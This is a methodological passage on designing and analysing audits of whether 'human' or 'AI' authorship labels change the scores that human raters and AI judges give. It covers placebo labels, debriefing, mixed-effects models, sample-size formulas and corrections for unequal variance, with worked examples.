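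A job title can also add prestige to a label. Sun and colleagues' participants saw health answers attributed to either "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", so the word "Professionals" may account for some of the extra trust. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), cited by Chae and colleagues, found that AI judges preferred work attributed to an expert over work attributed to a human, and ranked work attributed to a language model below both. An auditor who wants to use "a doctor" as the human label should pair it with something like "a medical AI" and treat the result as a finding about medical advice.

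A personal name causes a different problem because it may suggest a sex, an ethnicity or a nationality. Model names also carry reputations. Saraf and colleagues found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, no matter who wrote the post. When the judge was Claude, posts by Claude won 60% of its votes under their true label and 18% when labeled "Gemini". An audit would therefore have found a harsh penalty if its only AI label was "Gemini", but might have found none if that label was "Claude".

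The label should not name a model when the audit is about AI in general. If the real system shows names, as a public ranking of models does, the auditor should test several names and report the results for each separately. Results for a named model also go out of date quickly, because its reputation changes when competitors overtake it.

Many real texts are written partly by humans and partly by AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, told Japanese readers that a certain percentage of a text "was generated or edited by AI" and highlighted those sentences. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o had written all the texts, so the researchers could change the stated percentage without changing the text. However, "generated or edited" covers everything from composing a paragraph to correcting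 a comma, so readers may have pictured very different kinds of AI involvement.

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) treated editing and partial generation as separate AI roles and varied how much detail the disclosure gave. But its AI-edited articles were easier to read than the partly generated ones, so a difference in results between the two roles could come from the articles themselves. Testing both descriptions on the same article would avoid this.

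Regulators have also struggled to distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted content. The European Commission dropped that classification from the second draft of its labeling code. According to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, the official EU icons still include one for fully AI-generated content, one for partially modified content and a basic AI marker. An auditor studying European readers could test these icons unchanged.

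### No label, "author unknown" and the placebo

"Author: unknown" is itself a label, so it doesn't work as the neutral condition. It suggests that somebody looked for the author and failed, or that somebody is hiding something. In *The Silent Judge*, AI judges ranked work by an "unknown" source below work attributed to a language model. An auditor who used "unknown" as the baseline would have concluded that the AI label raises scores.

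The blind condition avoids the hint by omitting the line. But the labeled version then differs from the blind one in two ways, because it has an extra line and names an author. A placebo label keeps the line but removes the information about authorship, which separates their effects.

| Condition | Example | What the evaluator may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No line | Whatever they usually assume about such texts |
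| Unknown | "Author: unknown" | The author is untraceable or hidden |
| Placebo | "Batch: blue" | The same as in the blind condition, if the placebo works |

If scores under the placebo match those in the blind condition, the extra line has no effect by itself. If they differ, the placebo is the fairer baseline for both real labels.

A good placebo label is hard to write because readers can find meaning in a line intended to have none. Sun and colleagues gave AI judges a source line reading "[TAG]", which matches the real labels in form and position but looks like an unfilled template. Tapwal and colleagues describe their placebo as a credible badge that conveys nothing about the text, but a credible badge may well suggest quality. Even "Batch: B" could be read as a grade. Using two or three different placebos is safer than using one, and researchers can ask pilot participants what they think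 each line means.

### Where the label goes

A label in the instruction, such as "Mark this AI-written essay", comes from whoever set the task, so the evaluator may take it as a hint about the mark that person wants. A disclosure inside the text comes from the author, so it also shows that the author is honest enough to disclose. A filename or a detector's report doesn't suggest a desired mark or show that the author is honest. These are different treatments, and the auditor should choose the one that evaluators will see in practice.

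With AI judges, the way a label is delivered can also affect the mark. Popov reached the models through a service that removed the names of uploaded files, so the filename had to go into the prompt as text. In Popov's side test of file uploads, a filename naming Claude raised a Claude model's mark by 0.69 points when the text went through that service. The filename made no difference when Popov pasted the text into a different Claude setup, and it lowered the mark by 0.28 points when that setup received the text as a file. The setups also differed in other ways, so placement may not fully explain these results.

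A label above the text can affect how the evaluator reads it, while one below can affect only the judgment afterwards. Tapwal and colleagues also include a condition that first shows the evaluator a flipped label and then reveals the true one. This tests whether a correction undoes the flipped label's effect, which matters to a student whose work a detector has wrongly flagged as AI-written.

### Checking that raters noticed and believed the label

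An authorship label needs the same kind of check that Bertrand and Mullainathan ran on their names. In *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, Lahey and Beasley treat such checks as part of study design. The easiest check is to ask raters, after they score the last text, what its label was.

Ordinary attention checks don't show whether participants noticed the label. *The human-authorship halo* excluded 22 of its 580 recruits for failing two of these checks, but a person can read two stories carefully and still skip the label above them. Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues recorded how often and how long participants looked at the label. Participants looked more often when it named a human than when it named an AI, so they can notice one label more than the other.

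Raters may also notice a label without believing it. *Can Humans Tell?* has a suitable measure of belief, a slider from 0 ("certainly machine") to 100 ("certainly human"). Its participants performed close to chance at telling whether a human or a machine had written the news items, which suggests that the wording of a competent text will rarely reveal that its label is false. Blind raters should use the slider too.

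These questions must come after all the scores, or they will reveal the purpose. *The human-authorship halo* went further and kept every mention of AI out of the blind condition, including the background question about participants' use of AI tools.

Raters who don't believe the label weaken the measured effect. If a quarter of raters ignore an AI label that lowers scores by 0.4 points among the rest, the audit will find a drop of 0.3. Excluding the disbelievers can create an effect where none exists, because raters who find a text clumsy may be the ones who doubt that a person wrote it. Without them, the "human" group consists of people who liked the text, and its average rises even if the label did nothing. The main analysis should keep all raters in their randomly assigned groups, and belief should be reported separately.

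An AI judge will normally process a label that is in its input, so the auditor should save the exact input the model received and check that it contains the label. Asking the judge who wrote the text is useful only in a separate conversation, because the question could affect later scores.

### False labels and debriefing

In a crossed design that uses each label equally often, half the labels are false. If the judge is an AI and the auditor works on copies, the false labels deceive nobody. In a live marking system, a false label could lower a real student's marks.

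A false label deceives human raters, so a study that uses one usually needs approval from an ethics committee, little risk of harm and an explanation afterwards. Nakano and colleagues advertised their study as a survey on the quality and impression of written messages. After participants had given their first ratings, the researchers revealed that the study was about AI and offered full payment to anyone who wanted to leave. Three of the 264 left, and the other 261 consented again. This disclosure corrected the deception about the study's purpose, but the percentages that participants saw next were also invented, so a complete debriefing would have to correct those too.

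A debriefing should tell raters which labels were false and who really wrote the texts, and let them withdraw their answers. Auditors may want to delay it until the last rater has finished, because early raters might warn later ones, but they shouldn't delay it if the texts contain advice that somebody might act on. For example, a rater who read a doubtful health answer labeled "Human Professionals" needs the correction before leaving.

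Labeling a person's essay AI-generated can harm the writer, because in many settings it is an accusation. Writers should therefore agree in advance to both the human and AI labels, and their names should not appear.

Some audits can avoid false statements. If a person and an AI wrote a text together, the auditor can decide at random whether to mention the AI. Both labels are then true, though the one that omits the AI may still mislead, and the result applies only to AI-assisted writing. The auditor can also warn raters that some labels may be wrong. This is more honest than giving no warning, but raters may then ignore the labels, which would make a real double standard harder to find.

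### A complete design

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI label lowers scores for short explanations of everyday science, such as why bread rises. Raters see the instruction "Rate from 0 to 10 how clearly this text explains its subject to a newcomer." Authorship is irrelevant to that rating, so a sizeable label effect would be hard to defend.

The auditor picks 60 questions and obtains two unpublished answers to each, one from a paid writer working under supervision and one from a current AI model. All 120 answers are 280 to 320 words long and have the same plain layout. A specialist checks the facts. Separate raters score the answers in a pilot without labels, and the auditor replaces any question for which either answer averages below 3 or above 8.

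A one-line label appears directly above the text. It reads "Author: human", "Author: AI" or, as a placebo, "Batch: blue". The blind condition has no label.

A computer randomly assigns 600 human raters to the four conditions, 150 to each. Every rater scores eight answers to eight different questions, four by humans and four by the AI, in random order. Each answer gets ten scores in every condition, and no rater sees both labels. The numbers are illustrative, since the right sample size depends on how much scores vary.

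An AI judge scores every answer five times in every condition, which makes 2,400 requests. Each request opens a new conversation, and the requests run in random order so that an unannounced change to the model partway through would affect all conditions alike. The auditor analyses each AI judge separately from the human raters.

**Checks and debriefing.** After scoring the last text, human raters report the line shown above it and use the slider to show who they think wrote it. They then learn who actually wrote the texts and may withdraw their answers.

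**Main comparison.** Before collecting any scores, the auditor publishes a dated plan, known as a preregistration. It contains the texts' fingerprints, the exact wording, the rules for excluding raters and one main comparison. For each question, the auditor calculates:

label effect = ½ × [(human text under "AI" − human text under "human") + (AI text under "AI" − AI text under "human")]

The main result is the average over the 60 questions. The test is two-sided so that a preference for AI would also count. The questions are the units of analysis because repeated scores of one answer are not independent evidence about texts in general. The plan lists the interaction and the comparisons with the blind and placebo conditions as secondary.

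Suppose the average scores came out like this:

| Real author | Blind | Placebo | "Author: human" | "Author: AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| AI | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The AI label lowers scores by 0.5 points for the human texts and 0.3 for the AI texts, so the main result is a drop of 0.4. The placebo scores are 0.1 below the blind ones, which suggests that any extra line lowers scores slightly. Measured from the placebo, the AI label lowers scores by 0.3 points on average and the human label raises them by 0.1. If the blind condition had been the only baseline, the human label would have seemed to have no effect, and the auditor would have attributed the whole gap to harshness toward AI.

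## Measuring the effect and choosing the sample size

An auditor uses the recorded scores or choices to estimate the label effect and its margin of error. The margin is harder to get right because it depends on the number of texts and raters, as well as the number of scores or choices.

### Four measures

For scores, the usual measure is the mean paired difference:

mean paired difference = sum of (score under "AI" − score under "human") ÷ number of texts

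Suppose five essays have differences of −0.6, −0.2, −0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. The mean is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.27. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.12, which is roughly how much the mean would typically vary by chance between samples of five essays. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.64 to +0.04, so the auditor can't rule out an effect of zero. Pairing still helps a great deal, because a good essay and a poor one may score four points apart, and comparing each essay with itself removes that gap.

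When evaluators choose between a human text and an AI text, the corresponding measure is:

flipped-minus-true rate = share choosing the AI text under flipped labels − share choosing it under true labels

If evaluators pick the AI text in 42 of 100 pairs under true labels and 55 of 100 under flipped labels, the two rates differ by 13 percentage points.

A change of ten points means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, because chance moves extreme rates less. Cohen's h allows for this:

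h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂), with angles in radians

A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, and a rise from 2% to 12% gives 0.42. In *The human-authorship halo*, people chose the AI passages 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% under flipped ones, so h = 1.803 − 1.527 ≈ 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Like any measure based on choices, h still depends on how evenly matched the texts are.

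The fourth measure, the verdict shift rate, has two versions that are easy to confuse. *The Silent Judge*, by Marioriyad and colleagues, defines it as the proportion of verdicts that flip when two labels swap places, but calculates it as a difference between selection rates. GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. It picked the first answer 54 times when that answer was labeled "human" and the other "unknown", and 47 times after the swap. The paper reports a 7% shift, which means at least 7 verdicts changed, but up to 99 could have, if 53 went one way and 46 the other. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, has the same mismatch. By contrast, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) adds up the changes in both directions.

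If *a* verdicts move toward the human label and *b* move away from it, the two versions are:

net shift = (a − b) ÷ pairs

gross shift = (a + b) ÷ pairs

If 15 verdicts in 100 pairs move toward the human label and 8 move away from it, the net shift is 7% and the gross shift is 23%. An auditor needs both to judge whether the net shift could be chance. The standard test for paired verdicts is McNemar's, which divides (a − b)² by (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of verdicts that moved in each direction. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here the result is 49 ÷ 23 = 2.1, so the shift could easily be chance. If 7 verdicts had moved toward the human label and none away, the net shift would still be 7%, but the result would be 7, which is significant.

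The gross shift needs a baseline, because AI judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input is the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which draws on more than 10,000 repeated judgments, estimates that a judge gets about 14 outcomes wrong when it runs a 100-question comparison once, and about 5 when it takes a majority vote over 11 runs. The auditor should therefore run every pair twice with the same labels, count the flips, and subtract that number from the flips seen after swapping the labels.

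### A model with raters and texts in it

Audits with many raters and texts usually need a mixed-effects model, which estimates average effects while allowing raters and texts to differ:

score = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × source + β₃ × (label × source) + rater + document + (document × label) + noise

The label is coded +½ for "AI" and −½ for "human", and the real source is coded the same way. β₁ is then the label effect averaged over both kinds of text, β₂ is the difference between texts that really came from AI and those that came from people, and β₃ is the interaction. In the invented audit of science explanations, β₁ = −0.4, β₂ = +0.3 and β₃ = +0.2. β₃ is positive because the AI label lowered scores by 0.2 points less for AI texts than for human texts.

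The remaining terms are random effects, so the model treats these raters and documents as samples from larger groups. The rater term captures how strict each rater is, and the document term captures how good each document is. The document × label term is the document-specific effect, so a label can lower one text's score by half a point and leave another's unchanged. If each rater sees both labels, the model also needs a rater × label term, since some raters will mind AI more than others. If texts come in pairs that answer the same question, the model needs a term for the question too.

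Chae and colleagues used a model like this with random effects for judge and item, but without the item × label term. Omitting that term can produce false positives. In *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, Barr (2013) simulated experiments with 24 units, one factor that differed between units and another that varied within them. An audit has the same structure, because each document has one real source but appears under both labels. Without the equivalent term, tests detected a nonexistent interaction 17% of the time with four repetitions, 27% with eight and 40% with sixteen. With the term, the rate was about 6%, close to the intended 5%. Chae and colleagues' margins of error may therefore be too narrow, though the direction of their label effect seems reliable, since all ten judges scored items higher under the "your own selection" label.

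### Why a thousand calls on four texts are evidence about four texts

Extra repetitions can't make up for a lack of texts, as the variance of the mean paired difference shows. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

variance = (between-text SD)² ÷ texts + 2 × (call SD)² ÷ (texts × calls per label)

The between-text SD is the standard deviation of the label effect from one text to another, and the call SD is that of repeated marks for the same text under the same label. More calls shrink only the second part. Suppose the between-text SD is 0.2 points and the call SD 0.3, and the auditor can afford 1,000 calls:

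| Design | Standard error from call noise alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 texts, 125 calls per label | 0.019 | 0.102 |
| 100 texts, 5 calls per label | 0.019 | 0.028 |

An auditor who treated the calls as independent would report 0.019 for both designs. With four texts, that is more than five times too small for any claim about texts in general, and even a million calls would only reduce the full figure to 0.100. The smaller figure is correct if the auditor cares only about those four texts, as with a fixed set of exam answers.

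Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows how much bias researchers introduce by ignoring the variation between the pictures or texts they use. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that this applies even when the texts are not a random draw, as long as the researcher could have used others, and that the false-positive rate can climb toward 100% as participants are added. Evaluations of language models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such evaluations, cites work showing that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

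Repeated calls also tend to make the same mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates how many independent ratings a set of repeated ratings is worth. For the model whose ratings were most alike, ten repeated ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty would be worth 1.123 by extrapolation.

The simplest safeguard is to average all the calls for each text before testing anything, so that each text counts as one data point. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) took the same approach with about 2 billion data points, averaging them for each entity it compared.

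### How many texts and raters

To find the number of texts, the auditor picks the smallest effect worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists:

texts = (z₁ + z₂)² × [(between-text SD)² + 2 × (call SD)² ÷ calls per label] ÷ (smallest effect)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. With the same standard deviations, five calls per label and 90% power, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes 10.5 × (0.04 + 0.036) ÷ 0.01, or about 80 texts. It takes about 230 texts with one call per label, and 42 even with unlimited calls. The standard deviations have to be estimated from a pilot, which should include at least a dozen texts because a single text can't show the variation between texts.

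With human raters, strictness often dominates. In the audit of science explanations, 150 raters saw each label and scored eight answers each, so each label collected 1,200 scores on 120 answers. Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 1 point, the label effect varies between answers by 0.3, and the remaining noise is 1.5. Then:

variance = 2 × 1² ÷ 150 + 0.3² ÷ 120 + 2 × 1.5² ÷ 1,200 = 0.018

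The standard error is 0.13, and the smallest effect the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times that, or 0.37 points, just small enough to detect the 0.4-point drop in the example. Three quarters of the variance comes from differences in raters' strictness, so recruiting more raters would help more than giving each rater more answers. If every rater scored some answers under each label, differences in strictness would cancel out and the detectable effect would fall to about 0.19, provided that raters all respond to labels in much the same way. But raters who see both labels are more likely to guess the audit's purpose.

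The same calculation shows why averaging by question is not enough with human raters. A strict rater pulls down the scores for eight questions at once, so the 60 questions are not independent. A test that treated them as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.13. The mixed-effects model avoids this error because it has terms for raters as well as texts.

Claims about AI judges in general need many judges, just as claims about texts need many texts. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of 42 AI systems and found that adding test items can't remove the disagreement among judges over which system is better. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, the smallest detectable difference between systems was 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale. Label audits can detect much smaller effects because they compare each text with itself under different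 labels. Anand also found that the service relaying the calls had stored its answers, so 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. An auditor who missed this would conclude that the judge never varies.

### Popov's two studies

Popov's filename experiments of October 2026 illustrate these choices. In the first study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon marked four texts: an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching-certificate assignment, a model exam answer about Cournot competition (an economic theory of rival firms) and part of an unfinished book. Each model marked the texts under a neutral filename, two personal names (Sergey and Chen) and three AI names (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini).

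Popov used a free model for a pilot of 484 calls, which gave a noise level of 0.536 points. The number of calls came from this formula:

N = k × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is 0.536, Δ is the smallest effect of interest (0.1 points) and the power is 90%. The factor k is the sum of the squared weights in a comparison. Comparing one label with another uses weights of 1 and −1, so k = 2. Comparing three AI labels with two other labels uses three weights of ⅓ and two of −½, so k = 0.83. Dividing the formula's result by the four documents gives the repetitions needed for each document and label, which is 63 for comparing AI labels with others and 151 for comparing Chen with Sergey. Popov ran 152 repetitions, making 10,944 calls in all.

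This formula has no term for variation between texts. It ensures enough calls to measure the effect on these four documents, and the small standard errors in the results apply only to them. Popov acknowledges that there were too few documents to do otherwise. For the second study, Popov therefore had the three companies' models write 90 texts from 30 briefs, on subjects as different as eigenvalues and espresso, and treated the 30 briefs as the units of analysis. The eight filenames included a new human name (Catherine) and a version number that served as a placebo label. With twelve repetitions, the study took 25,920 calls and cost $47.66.

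The two studies compared AI filenames with different baselines, so their opposite results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are not directly comparable. In the first, AI filenames raised its marks by 0.123 points relative to the average of the neutral filename and Sergey. In the second, they lowered its marks by 0.120 points relative to human names only.

Popov's other estimates allow a fairer comparison. In the first study, Claude scored the Chen files 0.073 points above the average of neutral and Sergey, but 0.050 below Sergey. Sergey must therefore have been 0.123 above that average, exactly level with the AI names. Doing the same arithmetic for each judge, with Sergey and Chen together as the human baseline, gives the middle column:

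| Judge | Study 1, AI names against neutral and Sergey | Study 1, AI names against human names | Study 2, AI names against human names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.092 | −0.150 | −0.111 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.123 | +0.025 | −0.120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.203 | −0.220 | −0.127 |

In like-for-like comparisons, Claude went from roughly no preference to a small penalty for work attributed to AI. In the first study, it gave higher marks to files with a human or AI name in them than to `Document.md`.

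Even that smaller change may be due to chance. The first study's effect of +0.123 is the average of −0.15, +0.23, +0.19 and +0.22 for its four documents. With documents as the units of analysis, the standard error is about 0.09 instead of the reported 0.012, and the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to +0.41. Of the three judges, only Gemini has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. The second study provides much stronger evidence. GPT and Gemini gave lower scores under AI names than under human names on all 30 briefs, and Claude did so on 26. But people wrote all the texts in the first study and AI wrote all those in the second, so neither study shows whether the label's effect depends on who actually wrote the text.

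Label effects also vary widely between documents, which the averages don't show. In the first study, Claude scored files named after itself an average of 0.10 points below files named after its rivals, but it scored them 0.56 points below for the book extract and 0.75 points above for the exam answer. After correcting for call noise, Popov split the variation in label effects into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a document-specific part. In the second study, the document-specific part made up 36% of the variation for GPT, 37% for Gemini and 82% for Claude. The first study gives similar figures, but it used only four texts, so Claude's could be anything from 12% to 90%.

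The way the file reached the judge affected the mark more than any filename did. In the side test where the route reversed Claude's label effect, it changed the unlabeled mark even more. That mark was 3.56 through the relay service, 5.57 when Popov pasted the text into a different set-up, and 4.77 when that set-up received it as a file.

### Testing several labels at once

Popov's first study tested five hypotheses on each of three judges. If no label had any effect and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. Popov used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't below 0.05. For example, with three tests and p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, the first becomes 0.036 and passes. The second becomes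 0.06 and fails, so the third fails too.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones, instead of the chance of any false finding. It compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. The largest is below its limit, so all three results count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a search through many labels for ones worth a closer look, while Holm's is better when a single false accusation would do serious harm. A single main comparison chosen in advance needs neither correction.

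Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a standard error that is too small. Thirteen of Popov's 15 tests remained significant after Holm's correction because the calculation treated thousands of marks on four documents as independent.

### Whether a tenth of a point matters

A label effect of 0.1 on a ten-point scale is larger than it sounds, because judges use only part of the scale. In the first study, GPT-6.1 Sol's marks all lay between 4.6 and 6.5. Judges also favour certain marks. Three values, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Claude's replies, so an average drop of 0.1 could mean that one reply in ten fell from 4.5 to 3.5.

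The practical way to judge an effect is to count the decisions it changes. Suppose 1,000 essays have marks that follow a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the pass mark is 6.5. About 266 pass. Taking 0.1 off every mark makes 39 of those fail, or 15% of the passes. The number depends on how many essays score just above the pass mark, so if the pass mark were 8, only two would go from pass to fail.

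For rankings, the auditor can count the pairs that swap order. Five essays score 7.2, 6.9, 6.85, 6.4 and 6.35 without labels. An AI label on the second and fourth lowers their scores by 0.1, to 6.8 and 6.3. Each falls below the essay that was behind it, so two of the ten possible pairs swap. If the top two essays win prizes, one prize goes to a different writer.

A label can change decisions even when its average effect is zero. If the label effect in the pass-mark example averages zero but varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 30 essays newly fail and 36 newly pass, which is more changed decisions than a uniform penalty of 0.1 causes. So the auditor should use each text's own scores to count the decisions that change between labels, then subtract the number that change when the judge marks the same texts again under the same label.

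### How to report no bias

A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the audit was too small. To report that a label makes no meaningful difference, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) set out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain the usual procedure in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The researcher first sets the range of effects too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects both above and below that range. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

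Counting decisions is a good way to set the range. In the pass-mark example, an auditor who could tolerate 20 changed results in 1,000 would choose about ±0.05 points. Possible results then include:

| Label effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.04 to +0.02 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 to +0.07 | Inconclusive |
| −0.03 | 0.008 | −0.04 to −0.02 | A real effect, but too small to matter |

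The auditor has to fix the range before seeing the results. Popov's second study would have found a negligible AI penalty for all three judges with a range of ±0.2, but for none of them with ±0.1. Narrow ranges also require more texts. At the standard deviations used above, with five calls per label, an auditor would need about 260 texts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.05, even if the true effect were zero. Because the test concerns the average, the auditor should also report the document-specific variation.

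*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how to report a finding of no bias carefully. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five AI models, asking them to judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They also set equivalence limits equal to the disparities reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. For hiring rankings, the first round of data was too imprecise, so they collected more and disclosed that they had done so after seeing the result. They could then rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions, against a limit of 0.067. In lending and emergency care, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they treated those results as inconclusive.

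They also planted disparities of known size in the emergency-care rankings to test whether the analysis would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but for a planted 0.10 the interval still included zero. An auditor of AI labels can do the same by choosing a random half of the texts and subtracting 0.1 points from their scores under one label. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes the opposite check in its method, comparing two sets of results that differ only by chance. If the analysis finds an effect there, its margins of error are too small.

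## Known faults of audit studies and which ones carry over

More texts and raters narrow the margin of error, but they can't remove a bias built into the design. Critics of hiring and housing audits have identified several such biases. Some disappear when the audit uses texts instead of applicants, while others affect human and AI judges to different degrees.

Differences between human testers are one fault that does not carry over. Two testers always differ in more than race, and Heckman's *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) reprints audit results that suggest how much this can matter. With one pair of testers in Denver, five employers offered a job only to the White tester and none only to the Black tester. With another pair, ten employers offered a job only to the Black tester and none only to the White tester. An auditor who puts both labels on the same text uses no testers, so human and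 AI judges have none to react to.

### How a pass mark can create a false gap

In 1993 Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that an audit can find discrimination where none exists, even if the two groups are equally good on average and employers hold both to the same standard. This can happen whenever employers make a yes-or-no decision and think unseen ability varies more in one group than in the other. The criticism also applies to audits that use written applications.

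The same thing could happen with work attributed to AI. Suppose many magazine editors receive the same one-page pitch for an article labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The pitch doesn't show everything that matters, such as whether the article's facts are right, so each editor guesses at the unseen quality. The guesses average zero under both labels, but editors disagree more about AI articles, so the standard deviation is 2 under the "AI" label and 1 under the "human" label.

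An editor accepts the article if the visible quality and the guess together reach the pass mark. The editor accepts a weak pitch only if the guess is at least +1, which is one standard deviation above average under the "human" label but only half a standard deviation above average under the "AI" label. The editor can accept a strong pitch with a guess as low as −1.

| Pitch | Lowest guess that passes | Accepted under "human" | Accepted under "AI" |
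|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +1 | 16% | 31% |
| Middling | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | −1 | 84% | 69% |

Although the editors applied the same pass mark to every pitch, an auditor who sent only weak pitches would conclude that they favour AI, and one who sent only strong pitches would conclude the opposite.

Unequal spreads can also hide a real double standard. If editors required a guess of +1 for human articles and +2 for AI articles, they would accept 16% of both. Heckman argued similarly that if employers held Black applicants to a higher standard and the spreads differed, either group could come out ahead, depending on how well qualified the testers were.

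It is hard to predict which label would have the wider spread. Editors may expect AI articles to vary more in quality because some might contain invented sources, or to vary less because they think all AI writing is competent and dull. The bias would favor the label with the wider spread if editors accept fewer than half the pitches, and the other label if they accept more than half.

### Neumark's correction

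In the example, a better pitch raises the acceptance rate from 16% to 84% under the "human" label, but only from 31% to 69% under the "AI" label. Visible quality matters less when editors' guesses about the unseen part vary more. Neumark used this difference in the effect of quality to correct the false gap. The correction works only if the study includes applications of different quality and those quality differences affect decisions.

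The auditor converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the average submission clears the pass mark. Under the "human" label, the rates of 16% and 84% become −1 and +1. Under the "AI" label, 31% and 69% become −0.5 and +0.5. The better pitch raises the human z-score by 2 and the AI z-score by 1, so the spread must be twice as wide for AI. Multiplying the AI z-scores by two gives −1 and +1, matching the human z-scores, so there is no double standard.

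Now suppose the editors do apply a double standard by setting the pass mark half a point higher for AI. They accept 23% of weak AI pitches and 60% of strong ones. The z-scores are −0.75 and +0.25, which still differ by 1, so the estimated spread for AI is still twice that for humans. Doubling the z-scores gives −1.5 and +0.5. These are each half a point below the human z-scores of −1 and +1, which matches the penalty. An auditor who looked only at weak pitches would have seen a higher acceptance rate for AI, 23% against 16%.

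In symbols, the model is:

acceptance rate = Φ[(visible quality + γ − pass mark) ÷ spread]

Φ turns a z-score back into a proportion. For human articles, γ is 0 and the spread is 1. For AI articles, the auditor estimates both, and a negative γ is a penalty. This is called a heteroskedastic probit model because it allows the spread to differ between groups.

The method assumes that evaluators compare perceived quality with a pass mark, that the unseen part of quality follows a specified distribution, such as a bell curve, and that a given improvement raises perceived quality equally in both groups. The last assumption is risky in an AI audit because a double standard can consist of treating the same flaw differently. If editors give AI articles less credit for fluent prose, the correction may wrongly count this as a wider spread in unseen quality.

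Varying several kinds of quality, such as accuracy, structure and fluency, makes it possible to check the assumption that only the spread differs. If it holds, the AI label should weaken the influence of all three in the same proportion. If the label weakens only the influence of fluency, editors are probably treating fluency differently. In one set of simulations where the assumption was false, Neumark found that the method still reported no discrimination when there was none. When there was discrimination, the method got the direction right but the size wrong.

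Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names. One explanation is that employers perceived a wider spread of ability among Black applicants. Since fewer than 10% of applications got a callback, a wider spread would have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the discrimination. The correction raised the estimated penalty for Black-sounding names from about 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9, depending on which applicants and background variables the model included. But it also raised the standard errors to about 4 points, and the difference in spread could have been due to chance.

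### What happened to ten earlier studies

In 2019, Neumark and Rich applied the correction more widely in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* Researchers had run more than 80 field experiments on discrimination since 2000, but Neumark and Rich found only ten with the variation in quality that the method needs. These covered race, ethnicity, immigration and sexual orientation.

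| Market | Studies | Estimates showing discrimination before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 4 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Jobs | 6 | 13 of 13 | 6 of 13 |

The seven job estimates that no longer showed discrimination changed in different ways. In a Belgian study, a penalty of 8 percentage points for Turkish applicants became an advantage of 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a Malaysian study, a 15-point penalty for Malay applicants compared with Chinese applicants became a statistically significant 24-point advantage. That correction implies the spread was only about a tenth as wide for Malay applicants as for Chinese applicants, which seems extreme enough to cast doubt on the model.

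For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the correction barely changed the estimated penalty, from 7.3 to 7.6 points, but raised the standard error from 0.9 to 7.8. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the discrimination was real.

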